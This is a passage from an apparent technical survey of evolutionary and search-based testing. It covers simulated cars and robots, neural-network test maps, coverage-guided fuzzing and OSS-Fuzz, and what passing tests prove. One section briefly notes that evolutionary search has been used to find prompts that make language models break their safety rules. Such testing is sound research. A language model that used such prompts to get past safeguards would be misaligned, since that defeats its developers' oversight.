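Hudson and colleagues write in their abstract that the improved version leads "even in an extremely negative setting" to only about double the cost, which they describe as a rather good result for the advisor. The word "only" implies that the system can't do worse than the worst case found, but the true worst case may be worse, as with the smallest gap in the braking example.

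The experiment shows that the advisor can double the distance, but it doesn't rule out tripling it. The setting was extreme because every job changed after the system had adapted, but the search may not have found the worst sequence within it.

The searches on the basic system appear to have missed worse sequences. The four-job searches found a loss of 3.4 on average, but the best of the five found 4.9, so a tester who ran the search once would probably have understated the problem considerably. Suppose someone announces the worst four-job sequence twice, leaving the vehicles time to return to the depot in between. The vehicles would travel about 152 units, and the best route would be at most 30.6. This eight-job sequence should therefore also have a loss of nearly five, yet the searches with eight and ten jobs found nothing above 4.5.

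The results with the advisor are much more consistent, with worst losses between 1.9 and 2.1 for every number of jobs. This is some evidence of a real upper limit on the loss, because searches that get stuck often stop at different losses. But all these searches used the same operators, fitness function and kind of candidate. Hudson and colleagues also chose the number of generations by watching one search for each number of jobs and noting when it seemed to stop improving. This method can't distinguish a search that has reached a real limit from one that is stuck.

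A further reason to read the 3.5 as a lower bound is that the "very good" solutions came from another genetic algorithm with a limited budget, because computing exact ones would have taken years. Wherever that algorithm missed the shortest route, the true loss was larger than the reported one.

Hudson and colleagues emphasise the importance of their targeted operator, which made half of the mutations in the searches with the advisor. But they didn't report results without it, and in the earlier comparison, standard operators had been sufficient for the rescue team.

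### Guided and random search on simulated vehicles and robots

Some later experiments compare evolutionary search with random testing. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, tested a thermostat, a mobile robot and a car's lane-keeping system. Their tool, AmbieGen, can run in three versions with the same number of evaluations. The first samples tests at random, the second is a genetic algorithm that scores tests by how badly the system is likely to do on them, and the third is a genetic algorithm that also rewards tests for differing from others. The third version favours tests that no other test beats on both scores, rather than adding the scores together.

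AmbieGen saves time by scoring each test on a simplified model of the system and running only the final tests in the full simulator. The robot has to cross a room full of obstacles, and each room's score was the length of the route that a planning program would choose if it knew where all the obstacles were. Averaged over 30 repetitions, the best room had a route of 159 metres with random search, 278 metres with single-objective evolutionary search and 252 metres with the multi-objective version. On the thermostat and the lane-keeping system, both evolutionary versions scored almost twice as high as random search, with little difference between them.

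A long route isn't a failure, so Humeniuk and colleagues also gave the multi-objective version and random search two hours each to generate rooms, then ran the robot in them. The robot got stuck in an average of 9 of the evolved rooms and 2 of the random ones. This is fairly clear evidence that selection helped, because both searches used the same representation and simulator.

Choosing the score also took prior knowledge. The researchers had to guess that robots get stuck in rooms with long routes, and the guess turned out to be good. The simplified model for the car was rougher. Even after tuning, the largest gap between its path and the simulated car's path averaged nearly 14 metres, on a map 200 metres across. A fault that depends on the car's exact position in a bend could easily disappear in such a model, and the score would then not guide the search towards the roads that expose it.

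In *Dynasto* (2026), Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues tested two controllers that drive a simulated car on a two-lane highway. An opposing vehicle first learned by trial and error how to cause collisions, which used 3,000 of the 4,000 units in the budget. A genetic algorithm then used the other 1,000 to vary the starting positions, speeds, lanes and headings while the opposing vehicle repeated the moves it had learned. A control version replaced the genetic algorithm with random sampling of the starting conditions and kept everything else the same.

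The genetic algorithm produced more failures than random sampling against both controllers. For the second controller, the difference averaged 31% over at least ten repetitions. Many of these failures were variations on one another, so the researchers grouped them by the order of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. About 200 failures per controller fell into about 12 groups. The genetic algorithm covered around 10% more groups than random sampling, but the difference was not statistically significant.

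With so few repetitions, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 10%. Still, the result fits how selection works. Once a starting position produces a collision, the genetic algorithm tries similar positions and finds more collisions of the same kind, while random sampling chooses each position independently of earlier results. The genetic algorithm is therefore useful to a developer who wants many examples of one weakness, but its advantage was small for a tester who wants to know which weaknesses exist.

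### When a search finds the same failures again

Counting failures can be misleading in a more basic way. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared searches on three systems trained by trial and error: a car that parks itself, a humanoid robot that must stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that drives from camera images. A learned model predicted which test configurations would cause failures, and each search used those predictions to choose 50 configurations to run in the simulator.

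The simplest search, called ranking, draws 3,000 configurations and runs the 50 with the highest predicted chance of failure. It has no mutation, no crossover and no generations. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber both start from failures recorded while the system was being trained, and vary them to raise the predicted chance of failure. These are the average numbers of new failures over ten repetitions, using the strongest version of the prediction model:

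| System | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Different searches performed best on parking and DonkeyCar, and all three performed about equally on the humanoid. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorem, though the theorem can't be used to predict which search will perform best on a given task.

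On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures out of 50, but Xu and colleagues found that 33.0 of them were exact replays of failures already in the training record. Counting all the failures would make the genetic algorithm look about three times as good as ranking, although it found less than a third as many new ones. The 3.8 new failures were also much alike, covering an average of 1.1 groups of behaviour, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

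Xu and colleagues suggest that the search stayed near known failures partly because the prediction model was accurate enough to identify the dangerous region around each one precisely. Starting the search from those failures was probably just as important. Known failures are useful domain knowledge, but if a search starts from them and selects for a high chance of failure, its first candidates already meet that criterion.

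Random testing found fewer than one new failure in 50 runs on both parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on the humanoid. Ranking found far more, and because it has no evolutionary component, the improvement comes from the prediction model. However, the random result for DonkeyCar is oddly low. The fully trained car still failed on about 13% of the recorded roads, so it should fail on around six of 50 similar roads. The random roads may have been easier than the recorded ones, in which case the result understates how many failures random testing could find.

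Rewarding variety during the search can reduce repetition. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added such a reward to INDAGO, an earlier tool whose genetic algorithm searches only for configurations with a high predicted chance of failure. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, also scores how different each configuration is from those it has already selected. They ran both tools 50 times on the same three kinds of task and grouped the failures by the path the agent took.

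Rewarding variety raised the median number of distinct kinds of failure for parking from 5 to 7, while the total number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10. For the driving task, distinct kinds rose from 3 to 5.5. On the humanoid, both tools found only one kind.

The benefit depended on how INDAGO-Nexus picked one configuration at the end of each search, from a set that trades likelihood of failure against variety. It found about 7 kinds of parking failure when it picked a compromise between the two. When it picked the configuration most likely to fail, it found only 3 or 4, fewer than the original tool. Bartlett and colleagues tried eight versions and used one for the main comparison.

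They also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure in the driving task 67% sooner. But they ran a few of the driving experiments on a different computer, which turned out to be considerably faster, and didn't say which ones. Some of the time saved may therefore come from the hardware. The study also doesn't show what evolution contributes, because it compares two evolutionary tools and has no random baseline.

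### Maps of tests and their empty cells

Quality-diversity search, which found the elbow-walking gait, keeps a varied set of candidates because an unusual candidate only has to outperform similar ones.

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues applied the same idea to testing neural networks, including one that reads handwritten digits and one that steers a car. For the digits, a map might plot how bold the writing is against how broken up the strokes are. Each cell holds the image with that combination that the network came closest to misreading or misread most confidently.

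The search picks a filled cell at random, slightly changes the shape of the digit in it, and runs the network on the new image. It then measures the digit's boldness and breaks to find the new image's cell. If that cell is empty, the search stores the image there. Otherwise, the new image replaces the existing one only if it brings the network closer to an error. The search uses closeness to an error only to decide which image a cell keeps, not to choose which image to change next.

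A developer can learn more from such a map than from a list of failures. If the network misreads faint digits with broken strokes but not bold ones, the errors will cluster in one corner of the map. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that their search covers a wide range of features, whereas existing tools expose errors only in a narrow region. This is partly because they measured breadth by the features that their own search collects.

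Choosing the features takes human work. Zohdinasab and colleagues had people label existing inputs with whatever properties they considered relevant, then looked for measurements that matched those labels. The correlation between the measurement and people's ratings was 0.90 for broken strokes but only 0.05 for the smoothness of a digit. A map that used this smoothness measurement as an axis would still look orderly, but its cells would not group digits that people consider equally smooth.

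An empty cell in DeepHyperion's full map means that the search never produced a valid test with those features, so it is not evidence that the system is safe there. If the search did produce valid tests for a cell and the system passed them all, the cell still holds the test that came closest to causing an error. On a map that displays only failures, a blank cell could be either one in which the system works or one for which the search produced no valid test.

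Sometimes no such test exists. The driving map can use the number of turns and the radius of the tightest turn as axes, and a road without turns can't have a tight turn. DeepHyperion also rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square, so it may be unable to produce some combinations found on real roads.

A cell may also be empty because the search has not reached it. Suppose a valid combination of features is rare, and each new test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in its cell. After 5,000 tests, the probability that the cell is still empty is about 61%. The way the map grows also adds empty cells. DeepHyperion extends the map whenever a test falls outside the current range, so two tests at positions (2, 3) and (5, 1) create a rectangle of 12 cells, 10 of them empty. Those ten cells exist only because of how the program draws the map, and they provide no evidence of how the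 system would behave in them.

A tester could try to tell these cases apart by constructing a test for the empty cell by hand. If that works, the search missed a possible test. If it doesn't, the combination may be impossible, or the tester may have missed it too. Even a cell whose best test passes is only weak evidence of safety, because many roads have the same number of turns and the same tightest radius, and the search tried only some of them.

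### Failures that are not faults

A spurious failure is one that an invalid test, the simulator or the oracle causes, and that says nothing about the system under test.

Researchers usually deal with invalid tests by writing rules. AmbieGen gives a score of zero to roads that are too sharp, cross themselves or leave the map. Deciding whether a collision was the car's fault takes more judgement. Dynasto discards a collision if the opposing vehicle cut in or braked too close to the car, or accelerated towards it from behind in the same lane. What counts as too close follows from a formula for the safe distance between two vehicles in one lane. If v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the one in front, both in metres per second, the safe distance in metres is

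(v² − u²)/10 + 0.2v + 5.

The first term comes from assuming that both vehicles can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The second is the distance covered during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the last is a fixed margin. If both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), the safe distance is only 10 metres. The car covers that in 0.4 seconds, while drivers commonly learn to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 30 metres, and any collision that began with a gap between 10 and 30 metres would change from a valid failure to an invalid one.

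A short reaction time is reasonable for a computer, and an ideal controller could avoid these collisions. But the number of failures in the study depends on the chosen reaction time as well as on the cars.

Rules can also discard real faults. As written, Dynasto's rule about accelerating from behind applies to any moment before the collision. Suppose the opposing vehicle speeds up behind the car, overtakes, pulls in front at a safe distance and then slows down gently, and the car runs into it. The rule discards this collision because of the earlier acceleration, even though the car had plenty of room. Humeniuk and colleagues checked their rules against 50 hand-labelled scenarios, but these may not include unusual sequences like this one.

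Some failures disappear when someone repeats the test. Xu and colleagues used the fully trained systems to rerun thousands of configurations from their training records. From the counts they report, about 60% of the recorded failures for parking and the humanoid became passes, as did nearly 40% of those for DonkeyCar. Many of these were probably real mistakes that the system had since learned to avoid. But the reverse was also common, with 406 humanoid tests going from pass to fail, so chance or later training can also create failures.

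Rerunning each failure is an easy way to filter out simulator glitches, but it can also discard real faults. Suppose a glitch makes 1% of runs fail. A search that runs 1,000 harmless scenarios once each will report about ten failures. If the tester reruns each one three times and keeps those that fail at least once more, fewer than one will remain on average. But a real fault that shows up in 30% of runs will be absent from all three reruns about a third of the time, and the tester will discard it as a glitch.

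Repeating a test in the same simulator can't reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. Finding those requires another simulator or the real system. Borg and colleagues' findings about PeVi, for example, mostly depended on which simulator they used. If a scenario fails in only one simulator, that simulator may model the tyres incorrectly, or the other may be too simple to reproduce a real problem. Keeping only the failures that occur in both makes the list more trustworthy but less complete. An empty filtered list therefore gives a tester less reason for confidence than an empty unfiltered one, because the filter lowered the chance of seeing a real fault.

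### Language models

Language models seem well suited to evolutionary testing, since each test takes few resources and nobody can list everything a user might type. People have used evolutionary search to look for wrong answers from applications built on these models, and for prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The methods carry over fairly directly from vehicles, but the representation and the oracle become less reliable.

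Suppose a shop wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about returns. A candidate could combine one of 10 topics, one of 5 tones, one of 4 lengths and one of 4 levels of misspelling, and a second language model could turn each combination into a question. A program could try all 800 combinations in an afternoon. This would show very little about how the chatbot behaves, whereas trying every scenario in the braking example showed what happens on that grid. Each combination here stands for an enormous number of differently worded questions, and the chatbot may answer even the same question differently the next time.

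Checking the answers by hand would be slow, so the oracle is often another language model that judges them. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and that the judge rejects all of those but also 2% of the correct ones. In 1,000 random tests, it will report about 30 failures, of which about 20 are correct answers. An evolutionary search that uses the judge's verdict as its score will then favour questions similar to the ones that produced these reports, whether the chatbot or the judge was wrong.

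This makes a comparison with random testing harder to interpret than it was for Java classes. Suppose the evolutionary search reports 90 failures and random testing reports 30 with the same number of questions. If people check the answers and find that only 9 of the 90 are wrong, compared with 10 of the 30, the search has done slightly worse despite reporting three times as many failures. A fair comparison therefore needs people to check a sample of the reported failures from each method, and also some of the answers that the judge accepted, since the judge may miss errors too.

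## The record of deployed tools

Some evolutionary testing tools run every day on software that millions of people use. Coverage-guided fuzzing has the largest record, with tens of thousands of faults found, but people have found serious flaws that years of fuzzing missed.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. It picks one of its stored inputs, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer stores it and may change it again later. Otherwise it discards the input.

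Coverage-based greybox fuzzing is evolutionary search in the sense used here because it uses feedback from earlier runs, although Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016) call it "a random testing approach" in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain*. The stored inputs are the population, the random changes are the mutations, and an input's fitness is whether it reaches new code. No input counts as the best overall, so the method is closer to novelty search than to minimising the gap in the braking test.

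Fuzzers use different criteria for storing an input as new. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) describes two of the most popular fuzzers. AFL stores an input if it makes the program take a new branch, or take a known branch sufficiently more often than before. LibFuzzer stores an input if it makes the program take any branch a number of times not seen before for that branch.

Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the letters RIFF. Guessing all four bytes at once takes 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average. But suppose the program checks the letters one at a time, and a fuzzer starts from four zeros and replaces one random byte per run. Each run then has a 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting the R right. When that happens, the program goes on to check the second letter, and the fuzzer stores the input because it reached new code.

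If the fuzzer picks evenly among its stored inputs, it picks the most advanced input half the time while looking for the I, a third of the time for the first F and a quarter of the time for the last. On average it needs 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 runs. It needs no information about the file format, and at 1,000 runs a second it takes about ten seconds, compared with 50 days for guessing.

If the program compares all four letters at once, however, a file with three correct letters reaches no more code than a file with none, so partial matches do not guide the search. The easiest remedy is for someone to give the fuzzer a file that already begins with RIFF.

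### What the user still supplies

A fuzzer also needs a fuzz target, a short piece of code, usually written by a programmer, that passes the fuzzer's bytes to a particular function. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes an attempt to have language models write these targets. In one project, the new targets raised the number of lines reached from 77 to 5,434. In January 2024, many projects still had no working target from the models.

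The starting inputs can matter just as much. When Böhme and Falk began fuzzing a large set of open-source programs, the fuzzer often stopped reaching new code soon after it started, because the files supplied with the projects left little to discover. They removed those files so that they could measure progress. Much of the coverage in everyday fuzzing may therefore come from the starting files, though earlier fuzzing may have produced some of them.

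The oracle is usually a crash detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. False alarms are rare. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, used AddressSanitizer to check the crashes that a language model found in a video library and had not yet seen a false alarm. A language model that judges a chatbot's answers is far less reliable.

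Some testers also change the program. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* recommends removing checksums before fuzzing starts. A checksum is a number calculated from the rest of a file, so almost any random edit makes it wrong, and the program then rejects the file without reading further. Users may therefore need to know quite a lot about the program, even if they need to know very little about the file format.

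### What the tools have found

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since December 2016. After five months, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. The service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day. By May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to its project page (Google, *OSS-Fuzz*).

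Programmers fixed the faults that fuzzing found, which is strong evidence that the faults were real. Some were in programs that people thought were already well tested. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding these two related image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz. Both had been widely fuzzed and audited, and one security researcher had written that the easily found bugs in ImageMagick were gone. OSS-Fuzz found security problems in each program within hours of adding it, and eventually found more than 425 across the two.

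The totals can't show how many faults OSS-Fuzz missed. They also rise when new projects join or programmers add new faults to old projects, so a growing total doesn't mean the search is still making progress on any particular piece of code.

The totals also don't show what another method would have found. Nobody ran blind fuzzing on the same projects and machines for eight years, or spent the same amount on having experts read the code. Böhme and Falk ran a small preliminary comparison with up to 32 fuzzers in parallel. Sharing stored inputs between machines made a very large difference to coverage. When each machine kept its own inputs, adding machines helped little more than adding fuzzers that used no feedback. So the benefit of feedback depends on whether machines share inputs, at least for coverage, which is all the comparison measured.

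Sapienz, a more conventional evolutionary tool, evolves sequences of taps and other actions in a phone app, favouring those that cover more code, cause more crashes and use fewer steps. Facebook's paper *Sapienz* describes the tool's deployment on the company's Android app from September 2017, where it came to run tens of thousands of test cases a day. Engineers found that 75% of the tool's reports led to fixes.

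This figure shows that the reports were worth engineers' time, but it does not measure what share of the faults the tool found. If an app had 1,000 faults and a tool reported 100 problems, 75 of them real, the tool would score 75% while missing 925 faults. Facebook also gives no comparison with simpler tools such as Monkey, which had done very well against more sophisticated ones in earlier experiments.

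Facebook's Sapienz acts only through the app's screens, so an ordinary user could in principle run into any problem it reports. This avoids many spurious failures, but Facebook says it makes the search harder to guide. The company still expects engineers to design some tests better than Sapienz because they know more about the app.

The car maker Daimler tried evolutionary testing as part of the EvoTest project. Vos reports that the project carried out case studies on real automotive and telecommunications software, with and without access to the code. She considers the results very promising, but doesn't say how many faults were found or missed, or compare the method with another. Daimler also supplied some of the project's expertise in evolutionary testing, so it was not an independent judge. The case studies show that the method could be applied to industrial software, but not that it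 worked better than the alternatives.

### Code that the search never reached

The flaws that other people found after years of fuzzing are the most useful part of the record for certification. Many of them were in code that the fuzzer never ran.

GStreamer plays audio and video on many Linux desktops. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139 targets, and the targets for the compression program bzip2 reached 93% of its code. Seven years without a crash would have been no evidence about the roughly 81% of GStreamer's code that the fuzzer did not run.

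A coverage figure can also leave out software that users depend on. Poppler, which displays PDF files, had 16 targets and about 60% coverage. But the document viewer that uses Poppler on many Linux computers also relied on the DjVuLibre library, which the OSS-Fuzz build did not include and in which GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability. A third project, Exiv2, handles information stored in image files, and people were still reporting new vulnerabilities in it after more than three years of fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to testers concentrating on code that reads files and neglecting code that writes them.

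Some projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to build, so the service doesn't test them. GitHub warns that developers may still think a project is protected once it has joined. Developers who see no new bug reports may not realise that the fuzzing has stopped.

Google's language-model experiment is a rough test of how much the entry point into the code matters. New fuzz targets written by the model led to 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, and Google thinks it had probably been there for two decades. Ordinary fuzzing found it through a new target, and Google says the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

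Google also mentions that AI had recently helped find a flaw in SQLite, a database engine that OSS-Fuzz was already testing in 2017. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that repairing a broken fuzz target exposed a low-severity, 25-year-old flaw in OpenSSL.

### Code that ran without failing

Reaching the code is often not enough to find a bug in it. Google's new targets found a vulnerability in cJSON, a library that reads a common data format. The vulnerability was in a function that a human-written target had already been testing. Google explains that different settings can make the same lines behave differently, and that line coverage doesn't measure this.

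GitHub gives an invented example of a web server function that has run 1,910 times without a problem but divides by zero when one number in the request, the padding, has a particular value. If the padding can take 65,536 values and each run draws one at random, the chance that 1,910 runs include the bad value is about 3%. Near misses don't guide the fuzzer towards it either, because every harmless value takes the same path through the code.

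A failure can also depend on the order of events. Suppose an image program applies four filters, A, B, C and D, each of which changes settings that the others use, and it fails only when they run in one particular order. There are 24 possible orders but only 12 possible steps from one filter to another. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB together include all 12. After those four runs, a fuzzer that records only the steps has nothing new to record in the remaining 20 orders. It may still try them by chance, but it won't store any of them as a starting point for further changes.

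Many services use the FFmpeg library to process video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one of the company's language models, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 16-year-old vulnerability in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tests had run five million times. OSS-Fuzz had already found 17 other vulnerabilities in the library by May 2017.

Carlini and colleagues explain that the mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010, so tests from before 2010 could not have ruled it out. The fault appears only when a count within a video frame is thousands of times higher than in ordinary video. If the counts had been spread evenly up to the critical value, five million visits to the line of code would almost certainly have included it. But fuzzers gave no more credit for reaching the line with a count of 500 than with a count of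 5, so nothing guided the search towards higher counts.

Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical. They also work for the company that made the model, and they present the discovery as evidence of how capable the model is. The case is still good evidence that running a line of code millions of times doesn't show that it is safe.

Fuzzers also miss failures that need a longer run or a larger input than their limits allow, and fuzzing for another year under the same limits would not reveal them. GitHub notes that fuzzers typically stop each run after 1 to 10 milliseconds and may refuse inputs larger than about a megabyte. One flaw in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes, and a flaw in the PDF library Poppler took 12 hours to reproduce.

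One partial remedy is a more detailed score. GitHub recommends recording which code ran just before each branch, and dividing the values of important variables into ranges so that reaching a new range counts as progress. In the web-server example, small ranges near the bad value would lead the fuzzer towards it. But if every new value of every variable counted as progress, the feedback would be of little use, just as novelty search is of little use when every different string counts as a new kind. GitHub therefore advises using this method on only a few strategic variables, and says that choosing them depends mostly on experience.

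### Faults that the crash detector can't see

A program can also give a wrong answer without crashing. The earlier shop program charges the wrong price for some orders, but a crash detector would report nothing because the program handles its memory correctly.

A tester can sometimes check an answer without knowing in advance what it should be. For a compression program, the tester can compress a file, decompress it and see whether the result matches the original. This check detects lost data, but not poor compression or slow performance.

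Carlini and colleagues reported no false alarms, but a tester also wants an oracle to catch the faults that are there. AddressSanitizer is very reliable when it reports a memory error, but it isn't designed to detect a wrong price or a missing permission check. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. OSS-Fuzz's bug totals partly reflect the same choice.

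These cases give no overall miss rate. Carlini and colleagues ran a broader test of language models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. With one attempt at each entry point, one of the models, Mythos Preview, produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories. This suggests that many crashes remain in code of the kind OSS-Fuzz tests. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of the 595 were previously unknown, and they did not give a fuzzer the same budget.

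### The cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk studied how much using more computers would help to find the remaining flaws, in experiments that took more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, four times each, and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 20 times each. They also ran AFL on six larger programs for four days or more.

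They estimated the results for thousands of machines from recorded times rather than setting the machines up. They treated eight machines, for example, as one machine working eight times as fast, and divided the recorded times by eight. This assumes that machines share discoveries instantly, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

Each time the number of machines doubled, the search found roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities in a fixed time, so keeping up a steady rate of new discoveries requires exponentially more machines. Known vulnerabilities are much easier to find again. With 512 machines, the time needed to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash fell from nearly six hours to under a minute. But this part of the result is true by construction, because the calculation divides the original time by 512.

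To explain the pattern, Böhme and Falk use a simple model of a fuzzer without feedback. If each input triggers a certain fault with probability p, the chance of finding it within n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The expected number of faults found is the sum of the individual faults' chances of being found, so it depends on how those chances vary from fault to fault. Böhme and Falk assume that a few faults are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely rare.

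Suppose one machine needs an average of one day to find the easiest fault in a program, two days to find the next, four days to find the one after that, and so on without end. The last column of the table is for the fault that takes eight days.

| Machines, each running for one day | Faults found on average | Chance of finding the eight-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 22% |
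| 4 | 3.3 | 39% |
| 8 | 4.3 | 63% |
| 16 | 5.3 | 86% |
| 32 | 6.3 | 98% |

At first, doubling the number of machines nearly doubles the chance of finding the eight-day fault. But it adds only about one fault to the total, because most of the easier faults have already been found and most of the harder ones are still too hard to find. After 32 machine-days, one more machine-day has only about a 4% chance of finding anything new, even though there is no limit to the number of faults.

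The pattern would not hold if all the faults were equally easy to find, or if only one were left. The model also leaves out feedback, which real fuzzers use. Böhme and Falk argue that the model still explains their results because the simulated curves look very similar to the measured ones. That is reasonable support, but it comes mostly from short runs, and on the larger programs they had to measure stored inputs and coverage instead of vulnerabilities.

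Their opening illustration also seems to contain a slip. They imagine that Google finds five new critical bugs by using 100 times as many machines, and say that an attacker with twice as many machines as that would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. But five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which would make the chance roughly even. The 15% figure is the share of a hundredfold increase, on a logarithmic scale, that one doubling represents. Their general argument doesn't depend on this number.

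Results varied widely between faults. LibFuzzer found the known vulnerability in c-ares, a library for looking up internet addresses, within 20 seconds in all 20 runs. It never found the known vulnerabilities in HarfBuzz, which arranges text on screen, or in Little CMS, which manages colours. A tester relying only on those runs would have seen no crash in either program, although both were vulnerable.

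A slowdown is not a reliable sign that a search is nearly finished. Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer AFL on libxml2 for 90 days because its coverage had unexpectedly begun to rise faster. They found two phases, each with its own steady rate of progress per doubling of time. Extrapolating from the first phase would have underestimated how much code the fuzzer had yet to reach.

Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed. Better mutations or feedback can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, which in the model means raising p. If the fuzz target can't reach a fault, p is zero and adding machines doesn't help. According to Google, fuzzing couldn't reach the OpenSSL flaw until someone tried a new entry point into the code.

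## What can be inferred when no failure is found

Testing that finds no failure can still be informative, even though OpenSSL had flaws that years of fuzzing did not reveal. If the tests are random, a tester can use the result to calculate an upper limit on how often the system fails. After an evolutionary search, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

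### Independent random tests

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, and a tester runs n independent tests from the same distribution as the uses. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is

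p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003, or about 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to one failure in a million uses would require three million runs without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one minute each.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.0003, fewer than 5% of testers would see no failures in 10,000 runs. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.0003. That probability also depends on how reliable the system seemed before testing.

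Suppose a company decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is good enough. A car that averages one accident per 100 million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without any, so 95% confidence would require 300 million test miles.

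The rule requires the tests to match what the system meets in use. Suppose a car fails in 1% of its encounters with pedestrians on rainy nights and never otherwise. If rainy nights make up 1% of the tests but 20% of real encounters, the car fails 100 times per million encounters in the tests and 2,000 times per million on the road. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests all pass. The tester would then report a limit of 300 failures per million encounters, far below the real rate of 2,000.

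The oracle also has to detect failures. If it misses half of them at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 0.0006. If it always misses one kind, as a crash detector misses a wrong price, the clean runs set no limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Why the rule fails for an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search breaks the rule's assumptions, because later candidates depend on earlier ones. Suppose a search makes 10,000 runs from 100 random starting scenarios, and each start produces 99 near-copies that behave the same way. The tester has seen only 100 different cases, so the limit should be 0.03 instead of 0.0003. Real offspring vary more, but there is no general formula for how many independent tests they count as.

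The search also draws tests from its own distribution, which selection keeps changing. In the braking test, it may spend most of its runs on short crossing distances because they give the smallest gaps. Finding no failure in 10,000 guided runs may then be weaker evidence than finding none in 10,000 random runs if the car has a fault at longer distances, but it may be much stronger evidence if any failures are among the tests the score favours. The number of runs doesn't show which is the case, so 3/n could be wrong in either direction.

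The rule can apply only to the random starting candidates, and only if their distribution matches real use. If there are ten and all of them pass, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%. A tester who wants both a guided search and a useful limit can reserve some of the runs for random tests. If 5,000 of the 10,000 runs are random and all of them pass, the limit is 0.06%, regardless of how the other 5,000 are used.

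### Counting what a fuzzer has seen only once

Fuzzing researchers have tried to learn more from a campaign that found no failures by looking at what else the fuzzer discovered. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows the idea from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Each fuzzer input is like an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program.

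The Good-Turing estimate is the standard tool for estimating the chance that the next random input takes a path not seen before. It divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If 10,000 random inputs take 400 different paths, and 20 of those paths appear only once, the estimated chance is 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

This is because 20 of the 10,000 inputs took a path that no other input took. An input picked at random from the 10,000 therefore has a 0.2% chance of having taken a path not seen among the other 9,999, and the next input should have about the same chance of taking a new path.

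A first failure would also be a new discovery, so it can't be more likely than a new discovery of any kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimated chance of a new discovery as an upper bound on the campaign's residual risk, which is the chance that the next input exposes an error when no earlier input has.

For independent inputs, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper limit in this example, 0.03% instead of 0.2%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether a fuzzer is still making discoveries.

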